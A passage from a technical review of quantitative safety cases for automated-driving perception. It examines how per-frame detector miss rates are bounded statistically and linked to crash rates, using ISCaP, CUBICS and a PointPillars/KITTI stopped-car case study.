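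F(i,j)[γ(i,j,1), …, γ(i,j,m)] ≤ γ(i,j, sequence)

F(i,j) is the linking expression for scenario i under condition j, and γ(i,j,k) is the limit on the probability of error type k in a single frame in the same scenario and condition. F(i,j) must never decrease when an error rate increases, because otherwise substituting upper limits for the error rates would not guarantee an upper limit on F(i,j).

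Suppose that, in the left turn, the vehicle pulls out only if the detector misses the oncoming car in all ten frames of the preceding second. If the misses are independent and each has probability p, the linking expression is p¹⁰. The detector can then miss the car in up to about 13% of frames and still stay below the dry-weather limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is an easy target. Without assuming independence, engineers can say only that ten misses are no more likely than a single miss. The linking expression is then p itself, and the detector can miss the car in no more than two frames in a billion.

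The right expression depends on why the detector misses the car. Salay and colleagues argue that errors due to rain may be independent from frame to frame, because the drops fall in different places each time, but that errors due to the way a car's surface reflects light are not, because the surface is the same in every frame. ISCaP therefore allows each perception condition its own linking expression.

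Engineers can do this only for conditions they know about. If one oncoming car in a thousand has a finish that makes the detector miss it in every frame, the detector's miss rate per frame rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the probability of a dangerous sequence rises to at least one in a thousand, which is 500,000 times the limit. The step from frames to sequences is therefore the most fragile one in the template. Salay and colleagues acknowledge the problem for unusual cars and propose separate expressions for typical and atypical cars as future work.

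### A metric that ignores harmless errors

The claims at the frame level define what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware performance metrics. For a test set of N frames from scenario i under condition j, the metric for error type k is:

m(i,j,k) = (number of frames whose output C(x) is in the set of type-k errors) / N

The set of outputs that count as a given error depends on the true label. If the label shows an oncoming car, the set for "misses the oncoming car" contains every output without that car, whether or not the rest of the output is correct. Definition 9 in the preprint has "∉" (not in) where it should have "∈" (in). Taken literally, it would count the frames without the error, so a perfect detector would get the worst possible score. The rest of the paper treats m as an estimate of the error probability, so this is a misprint. To turn the estimate into a limit, the team adds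 an allowance for sampling error and must show that the test frames are representative.

The usual metrics treat errors more evenly. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and mean average precision combines recall with the share of detections that are real, averaged over object classes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector that misses a parked car 50 m away in the next lane. Its recall falls by as much as if it had missed a car 10 m ahead on a collision course. Kaul and colleagues calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error, for three detection systems on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Many of the rest were also harmless, because their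 filter ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that seemed to require critical braking were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

Choosing a detector by its mean average precision could therefore mean choosing the less safe one. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report how strongly several metrics correlated with the collision rate in simulated driving. The correlation was 0.699 for mean average precision and 0.925 for a combined score that also rewards boxes for covering the whole object, as seen from the vehicle, and for not placing it too far away. Such a score is good for ranking detectors, but no formula converts it into crashes per hour. An ISCaP metric is a probability, so it can be used directly in the linking expression.

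The risk-aware metric counts an error only if it could form part of a dangerous sequence in the scenario. Missing the oncoming car in one frame is usually harmless, but the metric counts it because missing the car in ten consecutive frames would be dangerous. The metric covers one component at a time, and ISCaP assumes that everything else works as designed, so the calculation excludes interactions between errors in different components. *EPSM* (2025) instead combines object detection and lane detection in a single safety score, because errors in the two tasks can interact.

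### Where the choice of detector matters

Salay and colleagues state that changing the detector directly affects only the frame-level claims. The scenarios describe traffic, the perception conditions describe the surroundings, and the dangerous sequences depend on the vehicle's braking, its planning software and the tracker, which keeps following an object through short gaps in detection. None of these depends on which detector is used. A team that replaces its detector can run the new one on the same test sets and use the new error rates to recompute all the higher-level claims.

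This attractive feature of the template holds only approximately, because other parts of the calculation can also depend on the detector. Salay and colleagues note that exposure depends on the detector if the vehicle avoids busy roads because its detector performs badly there. The linking expression is a more serious exception. Two detectors can miss the same share of frames, but if one of them misses long runs of frames rather than scattered single ones, an expression that assumes independent misses is wrong for that detector. The crash factor can change too, unless the team has set it to 1, because one detector's dangerous sequences may be longer than another's.

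### How much failure can a vehicle tolerate?

In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), researchers at City, University of London and Intel, ask what failure rate a perception system may have if the vehicle is to be safe enough. Their model uses six vehicle states rather than a list of scenarios. At any time, the vehicle is driving normally, reacting to a false alarm, facing a hazard it has recognised, facing one it has overlooked, facing one it recognised late, or in an accident, which ends the run.

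The frequency of hazards comes from drone recordings of German motorways, using traffic at 100 to 130 km/h. A hazard was any situation with less than five seconds to a collision, assuming the car in front might brake and the one behind might accelerate. By this definition, a new hazard begins about 18 seconds after the last one ends and lasts about four seconds on average.

If the vehicle overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving is almost 2%. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the probability is about 8%. So perception can fail much more often than the vehicle may crash, since most failures happen when there is nothing to hit or the hazard passes by itself. Popov and colleagues set a target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, which is nearly 70 times BMW's illustrative human rate for severe injuries. Their figures imply that the vehicle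 could meet this target while overlooking almost six hazards in 10,000.

That answer depends on the chance that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, which nobody measured. In the model, the chance is only about one in 9,000, at the low end of the values that Popov and colleagues tried. If it were one in 100, the vehicle could overlook only about six hazards in a million. In place of a measured chance, ISCaP uses physics and simulation to work out which error sequences are long enough to cause a crash. An analyst can then assume that all of them do.

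In Popov and colleagues' model, an overlooked hazard has the same chance of becoming an accident however long it goes unnoticed, so the duration could hardly have affected safety. They varied its average from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, saw no effect, and concluded that developers need not estimate it precisely. In ISCaP, by contrast, the number of missed frames determines whether an error is harmless or causes a crash, which is surely closer to what happens on the road.

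The City and Intel model better accounts for accidents that happen after the detector has correctly recognised a hazard. When Popov and colleagues allowed a one-in-a-million chance of an accident after each correctly recognised hazard, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours rose above 80%. Hazards are so common under their definition that even this small chance adds more accident risk than overlooked hazards do. An ISCaP argument excludes this risk by assumption, so the vehicle-level argument has to account for it and leave room for it in the threshold.

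### Incomplete lists and entangled conditions

No list of hazards for public roads will be complete, so the template relies on the unlisted-hazard bound to cover the hazards left out. But a catalogue of human crashes is weak evidence for that bound. People rarely brake hard for a pedestrian on a poster, so a crash that begins this way may be missing from the catalogue even if it would be common among automated vehicles. Salay and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the data on human crashes also applies to automated driving.

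An incomplete list of error sequences is worse, because the template's fourth claim sets the probability of a crash outside the list to zero. Engineers who doubt that the list is complete should replace the zero with a small positive limit and count it toward the total limit on crashes.

Missing perception conditions affect the arithmetic less. If nobody thought of low sun, turns toward a low sun count as nominal, and the probabilities still add up to 1. The nominal error rate is then an average over good and bad cases, and it remains valid if low sun is as common in the test set as on the road. However, the linking expression may no longer hold, because glare can blind a camera for many frames in a row.

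Another objection is that scenarios and perception conditions are not really separate. Salay and colleagues define a perception condition as one that affects what the detector gets right without constraining how the vehicle drives. But rain both degrades the sensor data and makes the road slippery, so it is more likely in scenarios with poor grip than in driving in general.

The formula allows for this because it uses the frequency of rain within the scenario, not its overall frequency. Using a single figure from the weather bureau for every scenario is valid only where rain and the scenario are independent. In the left-turn example, if rain fell during 15% of the turns instead of 10%, rain alone would contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is over the limit.

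Rain also changes which errors are dangerous. An oncoming car needs more distance to stop on a wet road, so pulling out in front of it is dangerous even when it is farther away and harder to detect. A sequence of misses that would be harmless on a dry road may cause a crash on a wet one, and a pattern that engineers worked out for dry roads would omit it. They can use the wet-road sequences for dry roads too, which is safe but pessimistic, or make the wet left turn a separate scenario and keep rainfall as a perception condition within it.

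Drawing these lines requires precise definitions. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center criticise ISO 21448 for its imprecise definitions and want consistent terminology in place before anyone defines a strategy for quantitative validation. Greater precision also makes the argument larger. Ten scenarios with five perception conditions and three error types produce 150 frame-level claims, and splitting each scenario into wet and dry makes 300. Each claim needs its own test frames, and a team will have the fewest frames for the rare combinations that matter most, such as an oncoming car in heavy rain at dusk.

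## How is an error rate established at the lowest level?

The left-turn calculation needs one figure from testing, the share of frames in which the detector misses the oncoming car. Suppose engineers test the detector on 100 frames, each from a different left turn, and it misses the car in 2 of them. The observed miss rate is 2%, but a detector with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 2 or fewer cars in about 12% of such tests. The engineers therefore need a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.

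### Three ways to treat a count

Salay and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error to the observed rate m:

upper bound = m + z × √(m(1 − m) / N)

N is the number of frames, and z depends on the confidence wanted. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the bound, z is 1.645 and the bound is 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.014, or 4.3%. The formula approximates the binomial distribution, which describes counts of independent errors, with the normal distribution. Salay and colleagues allow this when N is above 30, and their case study uses it with as few as 67 frames. But the approximation also needs a fair number of errors, more than the two observed here.

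The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution itself. It is the miss rate p at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have only a 5% chance. For f misses in N frames, p solves:

P(0 misses) + P(1 miss) + … + P(f misses) = 0.05

With 2 misses in 100 frames, p is 6.2%, almost half as high again as the normal approximation.

Werling and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. Before the test, they treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The test results turn this flat distribution into a beta distribution, whose mean is:

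(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

For the sample, that is 3/102, or 2.9%, which is a cautious best estimate and not an upper bound. 95% of the same beta distribution lies below 6.1%, which gives an upper bound very close to the Clopper-Pearson figure.

| Method | 2 misses in 100 | 0 misses in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 2.0% | 0% |
| Normal approximation, 95% bound | 4.3% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 95% bound | 6.2% | 3.0% |
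| Bayesian estimate | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The normal approximation fails when no misses are observed. If m is 0, the allowance is also 0, so the approximation would put the miss rate at exactly 0 after only 31 frames without a miss. With m at 0, the Clopper-Pearson bound is roughly 3/N, which matches the zero-event rule, and the Bayesian estimate is 1/(N + 2), about a third of that bound.

In one of BMW's examples, engineers re-enact a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track, and three sensor channels miss the vehicle blocking the lane 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% (the paper prints them ten times too low). For a function that runs continuously, such as estimating where the lane is, Werling and colleagues add one to the number of failures and divide by the driving time. With no failures in 2,000 hours, the estimate is 5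 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, whereas the 95% upper bound is 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour.

The choice of method matters more than these percentages suggest because the linking expression magnifies the differences between them. With p¹⁰, the expression for ten independent misses in the left turn, moving from the normal approximation to the Clopper-Pearson bound multiplies the result by about 36. Using the Bayesian mean for p causes a larger error. It gives a result about 2,600 times smaller than the average of p¹⁰ over the beta distribution. The mean is the correct probability that the next trial fails, but it can't simply be raised to a power to get the probability of a run of failures that share the same unknown rate.

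### What the test frames must be like

All three methods assume that the frames are drawn independently from the conditions the claim covers, and that someone can tell whether each output is correct. In practice, the test data must therefore meet four requirements.

The frames must come from the intended conditions, in the right proportions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes in passing that autonomous vehicles need probabilities within the ODD, not just a list of possible scenarios. Software engineers call such a set of probabilities an operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) observes that developers often collect balanced data instead, because they want the network to do well on every kind of input. A balanced set contains too many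 rare cases to give an accurate overall error rate. ISCaP mostly avoids this problem by testing each perception condition separately, but the frames within each condition still have to be typical of it.

The developers must not have used the test frames. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data so that the data can't influence the design even indirectly. Even using the frames only to choose between versions of a detector can invalidate the bound. Suppose every version misses 5% of cars. A single version has a 4% chance of missing at most one car in 100 frames, in which case the Clopper-Pearson bound would wrongly fall below 5%. If the team tries twenty versions whose errors are unrelated and keeps the best, the chance rises to 53%. ISCaP conveniently allows old test sets to be rerun on each new detector, but this makes the bound less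 reliable if the team also uses the results to pick the detector.

The labels must be correct. If the people who label the frames overlook the same rain-blurred cars as the detector, those misses are not counted as errors. Rechecking every disagreement between label and detector won't find them, because both missed the same cars.

Finally, the team must not count near-identical frames as independent samples. At ten frames per second, ten left turns can supply 100 frames, but a car that the detector misses in one frame may well be missed in the next. A standard correction divides the number of frames, N, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors within an encounter. With ten frames per turn and ρ = 1, the 100 frames count as 10 independent ones, and if the detector misses no cars, the upper bound on its error rate is 26% instead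 of 3%. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 18, and the bound is 15%. Taking one frame per encounter solves this problem, although the team still needs whole sequences to check the linking expression.

### Evidence besides test counts

Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, doubt that tests alone can establish a failure rate. Networks can respond very differently to similar inputs, and no team can test more than a tiny part of the input space. They would combine four kinds of evidence:

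- measured failure rates over a stated range of inputs
- tests for typical weaknesses of neural networks, such as whether detection survives artificial rain, noise or blur
- evidence that measures taken during design worked, such as checks on the training data
- evidence that safeguards work on the road, such as a monitor that notices when the vehicle has left its ODD.

Even a measured failure rate depends on how testers define a failure. They usually count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by more than some threshold, so a stricter threshold turns more detections into misses. Burton and colleagues want the test report to justify the threshold and specify which misses matter for safety.

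They also describe a tool that plots a network's performance against properties of the image. The network generally recognised large pedestrians more easily, but the plot showed some that it handled badly. An analyst opened those images and found that several of the "pedestrians" were cyclists. An overall miss rate would not have revealed this. In an ISCaP argument, the team could respond by making cyclists a perception condition with its own test set. Such evidence helps the team decide what to measure, but there is no formula for using it to lower a bound.

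It is also used to justify trusting the bound. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, attach separate confidence arguments to the points in a GSN diagram where test results support a claim. The team has to argue that the test set can expose the relevant faults and represents the input domain, that the measured quantity tracks the required performance, and that the results extend to untested inputs, including those with unknown causes of failure.

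Ordinary test sets do poorly on several of these points because they are likely to share the biases of the training data, and a representative set may contain none of the rare cases that matter. The 2019 paper illustrates the problem with a small network trained on street scenes. The researchers picked out ten internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian and masked that half in 383 images from Munich. The features were active for 80% to 85% of the unmasked pedestrians but at most 25% of the masked ones. The network could therefore have particular trouble with a pedestrian behind a parked car, and a count of misses wouldn't explain why. However, the experiment didn't measure how many more pedestrians the network missed when they were masked.

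A confidence argument does not change the error bound. If reviewers reject the argument that the test set is representative, the 6.2% bound applies only to the test set. They then have no bound for the road, so they should not accept 6.2% as one, even with slightly less confidence.

### Testing the neighbourhood of each example

Dong and colleagues, from Liverpool and other British institutions, quantify one of these extra kinds of evidence. Test counting records whether a classifier gets each test image right. Their reliability assessment model also measures how often the classifier gets slightly altered versions of the image right, and weights the result by how likely such images are in use.

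The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is narrower than the gap between examples with different labels, so that everything inside it should have the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues estimate the operational profile from data, which gives the probability Op(i) that the next input falls in cell i. They then sample inputs within the cell to estimate λ(i), the share that the classifier gets wrong. The overall probability of misclassifying a random input is:

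λ = Op(1) × λ(1) + Op(2) × λ(2) + …

The correct label matters here, because a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly stable and useless.

On three artificial datasets of points in a square, the model's estimates of the probability of error were 0.49%, 0.83% and 0.52%, while the ordinary test errors were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0.79%. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the robustness of these classifiers, but the way the method labels cells could also explain them. Most cells contain no labelled example, so the method decides the correct answer for the cell by a vote among the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the cell counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this vote is a strong assumption where the classifier fails across whole regions, and such regions are a central concern for a safety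 case.

The printed confidence bounds also look too tight. For the 0.49% estimate, the paper's formula and stated variance give an upper bound of about 0.88%, but the paper prints 0.4899%. The calculation seems to have used the variance instead of its square root, unless the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.

The method exposed a weakness that test counts missed. On two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs, normally trained networks made more errors around the examples than on the test images themselves. Training on deliberately disturbed images made these networks more robust, but on a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, it cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that so large a loss can make the classifier less reliable overall.

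Applying this method to road perception is harder. Real images have far too many cells to examine, so the method compresses them to a few dimensions and samples some of the cells. It covers only classification, not whether the detector places an object correctly or in time. For a simulated underwater robot, the researchers removed images with more than one labelled object, a step that would exclude most images of city streets. Altered copies of one image, like consecutive frames, show how stable the answer is for that car but add no new cars. The method is more useful as a robustness test alongside a binomial bound than as a replacement for one.

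### Keeping driving situations apart

A single bound can also hide poor performance in a rare situation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this by keeping a separate estimate for each situation. It uses subjective logic, which records how much evidence supports a probability.

An "opinion" in subjective logic divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, Herd and colleagues use:

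belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The opinion also includes a base rate a, the probability of success assumed before any evidence. The expected probability of success is belief + a × uncertainty. For the 98 hits and 2 misses above, belief is 0.961 and disbelief and uncertainty are both 0.020. With a = 0.5, the expected miss rate is 2.9%, the same as the Bayesian estimate that BMW uses. Subjective logic adds no new statistics here, but it shows how much evidence there is and has rules for combining opinions.

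CUBICS divides the ODD by properties such as weather and time of day. Each combination of properties is a situation, and CUBICS computes a separate opinion about the component for each one. It then combines these into one overall opinion, weighted by how often each situation occurs. The framework is designed for continuous updating from field data, where the vehicle's current situation may be uncertain. If one situation has a probability of 80% and another 20%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count of the first and 0.2 to that of the second.

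Herd and colleagues first tried this in a simulation with eight situations, one for each combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. They gave each situation a known failure rate, started with no evidence and ran 5,000 cycles. The estimates settled close to the true rates but stayed less certain for rare situations. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold. The simulation did not test how the method splits evidence between situations, because the true situation was always known.

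They then trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 labelled driving images, and examined its results on the 10,000 validation images. Recall here is the share of labelled persons that the detector found. The last column of the table shows the 95% Clopper-Pearson bound calculated from the counts.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty | Upper bound on miss rate |
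|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 | 35% |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 | 36% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 | 46% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 91% |

Even if the detector had missed all 22 persons in the fog, pooled recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in such fog or collecting more data. The sample is small, but if the 22 results are independent, recall in this situation is below 42% with 95% confidence, so the detector probably needs improving too. But independence is doubtful because several of the persons may appear in the same image.

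When Herd and colleagues recombined the results for the separate situations, average recall was still 0.653, but the stated uncertainty was about 21 times the pooled figure's. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor was between 15 and 25. The average stayed the same because the weights came from the same images. It would have changed if the weights had come from a foggier place.

Herd and colleagues are only partly right that the pooled figure is overconfident because it conceals the thin evidence in some situations and the uncertainty about how often each occurs. If the persons are independent draws from the mix of situations on the road, the ordinary binomial bound already allows for both. Much of the factor of 21 probably comes from the arithmetic of subjective logic. The uncertainty formula adds a 2 for every situation, so averaging over k situations gives roughly k times the pooled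 uncertainty. An uncertainty 21 times as high also corresponds to a distribution of recall only about 4.6 times as wide. CUBICS is useful mainly for the separate rows of the table.

Those rows depend on the base rate when data are scarce. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 changed estimated recall from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, but from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk. In the extreme case, the validation set had one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an expected recall of 0.33 for this case, with an uncertainty of 0.67. Herd and colleagues reasonably prefer this to a recall of zero based on one truck, but a safety case could not rely on the 0.33, since nearly all of it comes from the base rate.

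Assigning results to the wrong situation does more damage. To imitate this mistake, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into snowy nights or into fog at dawn or dusk. The snowy-night estimate changed moderately because it already had plenty of data, whereas the fog estimate rose visibly after even small transfers. By the formulas above, moving just 1% of the clear-day results, about 42 persons, would roughly double estimated recall in the fog, from 0.25 to 0.51. Herd and colleagues write that uncertainty rises as misplaced evidence accumulates, and conclude that such mistakes don't produce falsely precise results. But their uncertainty formula depends only on the number of observations, so the calculated uncertainty in the fog would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 even though the recall estimate would be wrong.

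As with ISCaP's conditions, defining situations more finely leaves fewer examples for each, which raises the estimated error rate even when the detector makes no errors. A thousand frames without an error give a Bayesian estimate of 0.1%, but if the team divides them equally among ten situations, the estimate for each is 1%, and so is the average. Herd and colleagues suggest models in which related situations share evidence, which would reduce this increase but add assumptions about which situations are alike.

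None of these recall figures measures the rate of dangerous errors. The detector's 35% miss rate covers every labelled person, including distant and half-hidden ones, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Counting only hazardous misses, as ISCaP requires, would shrink samples that are already as small as 22.

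## How are the low-level figures combined into one hazard rate?

Salay and colleagues applied their template to one hazard, in which a vehicle hits a stopped car because its detector misses that car. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar point clouds. The test data come from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings made in Karlsruhe by day in clear summer weather. Starting from counts of missed cars, they calculated a crash rate per frame.

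### How many missed frames cause a crash?

The vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h, or 11.11 m/s. It normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and aims to stop 4 m short of the car ahead, so at top speed it has to start braking 34.7 m from that car. Stopping takes 5.5 seconds, and in that time the detector processes 55 frames at ten frames per second.

A few misses do no harm, because the tracker drops the stopped car only after nine in a row. The vehicle then stops braking and, in the worst case, accelerates at 3.02 m/s². Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest interruption that makes a crash unavoidable is 0.48 seconds, starting 19.65 m from the stopped car, even if the vehicle then brakes at its maximum of 2.86 m/s². This agrees with the published braking rates, since after half a second of acceleration the vehicle is moving at 9.4 m/s with 15.3 m left and needs 15.6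 m to stop. Half a second is five frames, so a crash takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

The hazardous misperception pattern therefore covers every approach in which the detector misses the car in at least 14 of the 55 frames, in any order. Many of these approaches are harmless. For example, an approach with two separate runs of nine misses has 18 misses in total, but the tracker would bridge both runs. Salay and colleagues still count every such approach as a crash, which sets the crash factor to 1.

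*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the scenario for a camera-based detector and keeps its values of nine and five. A team with a different tracker or different brakes would have to work out its own figures.

### From miss rates to a crash rate

Salay and colleagues expected more misses in crowded scenes, which they defined as scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m. Crowding is the only perception condition they name, and they treat all other scenes as nominal. They tested the detector on frames with a car ahead, moving or stopped.

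If the detector misses the car with probability p in each frame, independently of the other frames, the linking expression is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P(at least 14 misses) = the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which k frames contain the misses. A slower approach has fewer frames and a smaller tail, so using 55 gives an upper limit. (One version of the formula in the preprint starts the sum at 1, evidently a slip.)

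| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Resulting probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution (the last two rows multiplied) | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches to a stopped car.

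For exposure, Salay and colleagues assume that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection and that intersections are 500 m apart. At top speed the vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame, so the exposure is 1.11 / 500, or about 0.0022 per frame. They call this conservative. That seems fair in free-flowing traffic, but a vehicle in a queue may come up behind a stopped car far more often. The pattern's hazard rate is the product of the three factors:

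1 × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.0022 = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame

This is the rate for a single pattern. The unlisted-hazard bound stays in the final formula as a symbol without a value.

### Three misses in 67 frames

The next table shows how the result changes with some of the inputs. The first row comes from Salay and colleagues, and the others are recalculated from their published inputs.

| Assumption | Dangerous sequences per approach | Crashes per frame |
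|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crowded miss rate of 0.045 measured on 1,479 frames | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Exact bound on the crowded miss rate | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tracker drops the car after seven misses, not nine | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One car in 100 is missed in every frame | 0.01 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A car missed once is missed in every frame | 0.07 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

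In the published calculation, crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, even though the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in nominal scenes. Crowded scenes dominate because the team had only 67 crowded frames, with about three misses among them, and so had to add a large allowance for sampling error. The binomial tail then magnifies the effect of this allowance. Raising the miss rate from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

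If the same miss rate in crowded scenes had come from 1,479 frames, its upper bound would be 0.059. Crowded scenes would then contribute about 1% of the total, and the final result would be about a ninth of the published one. A team should therefore collect more crowded frames before retraining its detector to do better in crowds, because the detector may not have a problem there.

The bound of 0.110 is also too low, because the normal approximation is unreliable with only three misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 11% would have a 5% chance of missing three or fewer cars in 67 frames. That chance should be 0.5%, because Salay and colleagues take the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound at that level is about 0.154. Using this bound raises the probability of a dangerous sequence in a crowded scene to 0.036 and increases the final result roughly sixteenfold.

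A smaller correction is needed because the template requires the share of crowded scenes within the scenario, but the case study uses their share of the whole test set, 3.5%. Among the frames with a car ahead, 67 of 1,546 (4.3%) were crowded. Using the upper bound on the 4.3% share in the published calculation raises the result by about 28%.

### When a missed car stays missed

The binomial formula assumes that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. If this were true, the published result would be much too high. A crash can happen only after the tracker loses the car, which takes nine misses in a row. With independent misses at the published upper bounds, that would happen in about 5 approaches in a billion. The published figure of one in 10,000 is some 18,000 times higher because it counts scattered misses as crashes. It could therefore still be too high even if misses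 cluster somewhat.

The published figure does not adequately account for cars that the detector misses in every frame, as in the left-turn example. If every miss were of this kind, the probability of a dangerous sequence would be about 0.07, or 700 times the published figure. If the detector missed just one car in 100 this way, which is more plausible, the probability would still be about 0.01, or 100 times the published figure.

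The calculation can fail even if the detector misses a car in only some frames. Fourteen misses in 55 frames is about a quarter, so a detector that misses a particular car in 40% of frames, independently, will reach 14 misses in about 99% of approaches. If miss rates differ from car to car, the probability of a dangerous sequence is therefore roughly the share of cars that the detector misses more than a quarter of the time. With an average miss rate of 5%, that share could be close to zero, or it could be one in ten if the detector misses those cars half the time and never misses the others.

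The separate linking expression that Salay and colleagues propose for unusual cars would work if the team knew how common such cars are and how often the detector misses them. The persistent misses would add no more than the published 10⁻⁴ only if they affected at most one approach in 10,000. The team must also decide in advance which cars are unusual, which is difficult because it may not be known what makes a car hard to detect until the detector has missed it.

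### Measurements of persistent misses

Several studies suggest that misses persist, but none measures how often PointPillars misses a stopped car in 14 or more frames of one approach.

A false assumption of independence can also make a tracker drop a real car too early. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call detections at nearby moments "highly correlated". In one KITTI recording, their lidar detector missed a car ahead for three frames, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Before the misses, the tracker's estimated probability that the car existed was 99.9%. If the tracker treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, this estimate falls to 11% after three misses. Motro and Ghosh therefore gave each tracked object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends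 to last from one frame to the next. With this change, the estimate falls only to 87.5%.

Motro and Ghosh tested the change on recordings of 281 vehicles. It raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 for a weaker detector, but only from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong one. They suggest that the strong detector makes few unexpected misses once the tracker allows for cars hidden behind other objects. This is mildly reassuring, but if a detector always missed one car in 100, only about three of the 281 vehicles would be affected, and they could easily go unnoticed in an average score.

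The 2019 paper that introduced the *nuScenes* driving dataset proposes a more direct measure, the longest gap in each object's track. It compares PointPillars with MonoDIS, a camera-based detector. The two had almost the same mean average precision, 30.5% and 30.4%, but the tracks built from MonoDIS's detections had more gaps, but shorter ones. Detectors with similar scores can therefore differ in how long their misses last.

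Evidence from a newer lidar detector, CenterPoint, is less direct. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, found that it missed at least one road user in a 50 m corridor ahead of the vehicle in 15.25% of 6,019 test frames. They trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one version scored 0.692 for misses in the current frame and 0.687 for misses 1.5 seconds later. Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors may contribute to the similarity between these scores. Scenes that stay difficult could also explain it, but they would violate the independence assumption too. The monitor is not yet good enough to solve the problem, because even the best version would raise a false alarm in 76% of the frames without a miss if it were set to catch 95% of the frames with one.

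The calculation also assumes that the tracker holds the car through nine missed frames. If it held the car through only seven, the final result would be almost nine times as high. Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, gave seven trackers the same lidar detections of pedestrians on a university campus. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in the right place in 45.4% of cases. Their own tracker did in 37.0%, and the other five in less than 1%. These percentages don't apply to the stopped car, because a stopped car is much easier to predict than a walking person, and a vehicle can brake for an obstacle without knowing its identity. But they show that a team has to test how long its tracker can hold an object without detections.

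*Immortal Tracker* (2021) also found that trackers end tracks too early. On Waymo's public driving data, this caused 99.9% of the cases in which CenterPoint's tracker gave a vehicle a new identity. Detection gaps long enough to cause this clearly occur, though some arise because another object hides the vehicle.

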